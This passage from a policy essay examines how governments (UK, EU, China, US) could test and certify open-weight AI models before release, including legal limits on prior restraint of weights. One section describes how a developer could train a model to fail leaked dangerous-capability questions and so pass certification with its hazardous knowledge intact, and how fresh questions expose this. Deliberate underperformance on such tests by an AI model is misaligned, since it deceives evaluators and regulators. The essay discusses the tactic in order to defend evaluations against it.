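UK AISI has no power to license models or stop a release, and developers give it early access voluntarily. It influences them by finding faults they want to fix. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre, CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

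The institute also advises regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links help its findings reach people who can act on them. They would raise more concern if the institute began granting certificates, because an adviser to the prime minister would then help decide which companies could publish their models.

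This influence is weakest when an open developer refuses to cooperate. If the developer won't share the model early, the institute can only download the weights when everyone else does, which is too late to affect the release. To change this, the institute would need a statutory right of access, as the Commons committee has pointed out, and also the power to delay the release.

### What the EU requires of open models

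The EU's AI Act gives its regulator much stronger powers. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold.

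Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to do four things, whether or not it publishes the weights:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

Under the voluntary code of practice, developers should build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they will release the model. The code's duty to keep weights secure ends once the developer publishes them. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

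The Act's open-source exemption is narrower than people often think. Article 53 excuses developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would therefore pass the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk, 10^25 operations, after about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a frontier model.

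A smaller model may also fail to qualify because of its licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or add restrictions once a product reaches a certain number of users. Moonshot's licence, which requires larger sellers to sign a separate agreement, would probably be excluded.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to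 comply.

These powers still don't amount to certification. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before publishing, and a recall cannot remove copies from private machines. The AI Office would do best to use the early notice to start testing during training. According to its website, it had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included policy specialists and economists as well as technical experts.

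EU law also limits how much testing the Office can demand. Mougan and colleagues explain that a required evaluation must be proportionate. It must produce useful information about the risk, it must be no more burdensome than any equally effective test, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Regulators have some discretion where the science is complex, and the binding precautionary principle supports continuing to test while serious doubts remain. Publishing the weights would strengthen the case for an expensive test, because later monitoring could not make up for a mistake. But the Office would have to justify such a test for the particular model, and could hardly impose the same tests on every open developer.

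### Chinese rules cover services more than weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The rules do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the domestic public. On that wording, a laboratory that only uploaded weights would not have to file. Most leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots, however, so the rules apply to them anyway.

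In 2024 the standards committee TC260 explained how providers should assess their services. In sample tests, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The committee also told providers that build on someone else's base model to use one that had been filed. This gives open developers a reason to file their models, because Chinese businesses could otherwise be reluctant to build on them.

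This refusal test covers the service as released, not the model after fine-tuning. TC260 advises open developers on risk disclosure and prohibited uses, and asks them to clarify who has which security obligations. Tse and colleagues present this advice as a recommendation, and it includes no approval step before release.

### Secret questions and public methods

All these bodies must decide how much of their testing to reveal, because published test questions can help attackers and end up in a model's training data.

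CAISSI's work with Scale AI, an American testing company, shows one way to limit this. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially harmful. Scale keeps the test data from developers so that their models can't learn it in advance.

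Leaked test questions usually help a developer raise a model's score, but in a test for dangerous abilities the developer wants a low score, which makes a leak more worrying. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of a 600-question exam and must score below 50 per cent to be certified. The developer obtains 150 questions and trains the model to get them wrong. The model still answers 270 of the other 450 correctly, which is 45 per cent of the whole exam, so it passes with almost all of its dangerous knowledge intact. A certifier could catch this by adding new questions, on which the model would still score 60 per cent.

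Open-weight developers can help keep the test questions secret by handing over the weights before release. Officials can then run the model on their own machines, so the questions never pass through the developer's servers. The government would have to guard the weights, but a leak would do less commercial damage than a leak of a closed model's weights, since the developer plans to publish them anyway.

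Outsiders can't find the mistakes in secret tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest answer worked as a shortcut on a standard biology exam, and a flaw like that could go unnoticed for years in a classified one. Reporting only the final score can also hide a lot. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that a test of a flight-booking agent might record a success while missing a huge mistake along the way.

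Publishing the methods but withholding the questions would deal with part of this, and NIST has begun to do so. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it sought public comment on draft practices for running and reporting tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports on a separate programme that grades models on data available only to NIST, in what NIST calls a "sequestered testbed environment".

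*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a different division between public and secret information, based on export controls. For decades the government has published the levels of encryption strength or computing performance that bring a product under its rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials reviewing AI models could likewise publish the categories of ability that lead to a review and the standard of evidence, so that developers could predict whether their models would be covered. De Mooy also wants annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, and neither these figures nor the published criteria would help anyone build a weapon.

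Two further measures would make withheld questions easier to trust. The certifier could publish a hash of the questions before testing, so that a judge or an inspector with clearance could later confirm that nobody had changed them to suit a result. It could also have a second laboratory write its own questions by the same method and compare the scores.

The second laboratory should have no stake in the outcome. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so Scale would be a poor choice to check a Meta model, however good its questions are. Scale says that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

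### Are weights speech?

An American law that required approval before publication would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards, but they would first have to decide whether publishing weights is speech.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting the release of dangerous models, argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. They think it likely protects training code, because engineers write and discuss it. But weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody uses individual weights to express ideas to other people.

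Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Bernstein won in a district court and again on appeal. Mark and Scher read the appeal ruling as protecting source code, which people can read, but not object code, which is meant only for computers. They think weights are more like object code.

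The precedent is weak for both sides. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. And because Bernstein's claim was about source code, the court had little need to settle the status of object code.

Opponents of approval can point out that the First Amendment protects recorded music even though hardly anyone can read the grooves of a record. Weights also contain the developer's choices about the values and style of a model's output. Publishing them strengthens the argument for protection, because researchers study published weights and discuss what they find.

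Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment likely protects text that people create with a model, and that it covers listeners as well as speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, so American users might be able to challenge a ban on a Chinese model even if its developer could not. Congress would be wise to assume that weights have some protection when it writes any approval law.

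### Which test would a court apply?

The amount of protection would depend on what the government was trying to stop.

| How a court might see the rule | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | A rational reason for the rule |
| The rule targets what a model can do | An important public interest, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary |
| The rule targets the ideas a model expresses | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
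| The rule is a classic prior restraint, such as an order against printing an article | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat |

A certificate limited to weapons and hacking would most likely face the second test. In 2001 a federal appeals court applied it to an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that code is partly speech but upheld the order because it was aimed at what the program did. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied the same test when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and it gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security.

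A certificate that depended on a model's account of Chinese history, or on its political balance, would probably fail the third test. This is another reason to keep CAISI's narrative tests out of certification.

The fourth test is harder still. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply it if the government classifies AI research, but to treat approval of models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which is easier to defend. An outright ban can also fail in practice. In 1979 a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A government that tried to suppress one open model while an equally capable one was on Hugging Face would have much the same difficulty.

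### Drafting an approval rule that could survive

In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films and described the safeguards that a licensing system needs. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. If they want to keep a film from the public, they must go to court and prove their case, and the court must decide promptly. In 2002 the Court relaxed some of these requirements for permits that don't depend on the content of speech, but it still expected clear standards and a real chance to appeal. A certification law for model weights that met the 1965 requirements would be safer whichever ruling applied.

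Those safeguards could also help with late reviews. The Court allowed a brief restraint to preserve the existing situation until a judge could rule, which before release would mean keeping the weights private. A law could therefore give reviewers 30 days, then require them either to approve the model or to file a case within five more days. The weights would stay private until the judge made a first decision.

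Clear standards would limit officials' discretion. If the law barred models that exceed a stated score on weapons or hacking tests, a judge could check whether a refusal was justified. A rule against "unsafe" models would let officials refuse almost anything. The law should also forbid refusals based on a model's opinions. To show that the burden was no greater than necessary, it could exempt models that add no danger beyond that of models people can already download, and let developers offer a model as a monitored service where that would be safe enough.

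Only Congress can provide the necessary authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to show clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Since 2024 they have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A statute should therefore expressly mention the publication of weights, so that officials do not have to argue that it counts as "deployment". MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to work with Congress on a public framework. They warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese open weights.

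Mark and Scher consider slow administrative procedure one of the largest obstacles to an approval system. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, then take and answer comments, which often takes more than a year. A test set this way could be obsolete by the time it took effect. Congress could instead write the hazards and the acceptable level of harm into the statute, and let the agency update the tests through a faster procedure that developers could challenge afterwards.

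The constitutional guarantee of due process would also entitle a developer to fair treatment. Mark and Scher think this poses little threat to an approval system, provided the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Secret testing makes due process harder to provide. In 2014, after the president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a naval site, a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

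De Mooy wants AI developers to have similar rights, with a written explanation, narrow redactions and an appeal to a different authority. If a model failed a classified exam, the certifier could tell the developer the score and the hazard concerned, and provide a few harmless sample questions of similar difficulty. A judge with access to the full exam could then decide whether the result justified keeping the weights private.
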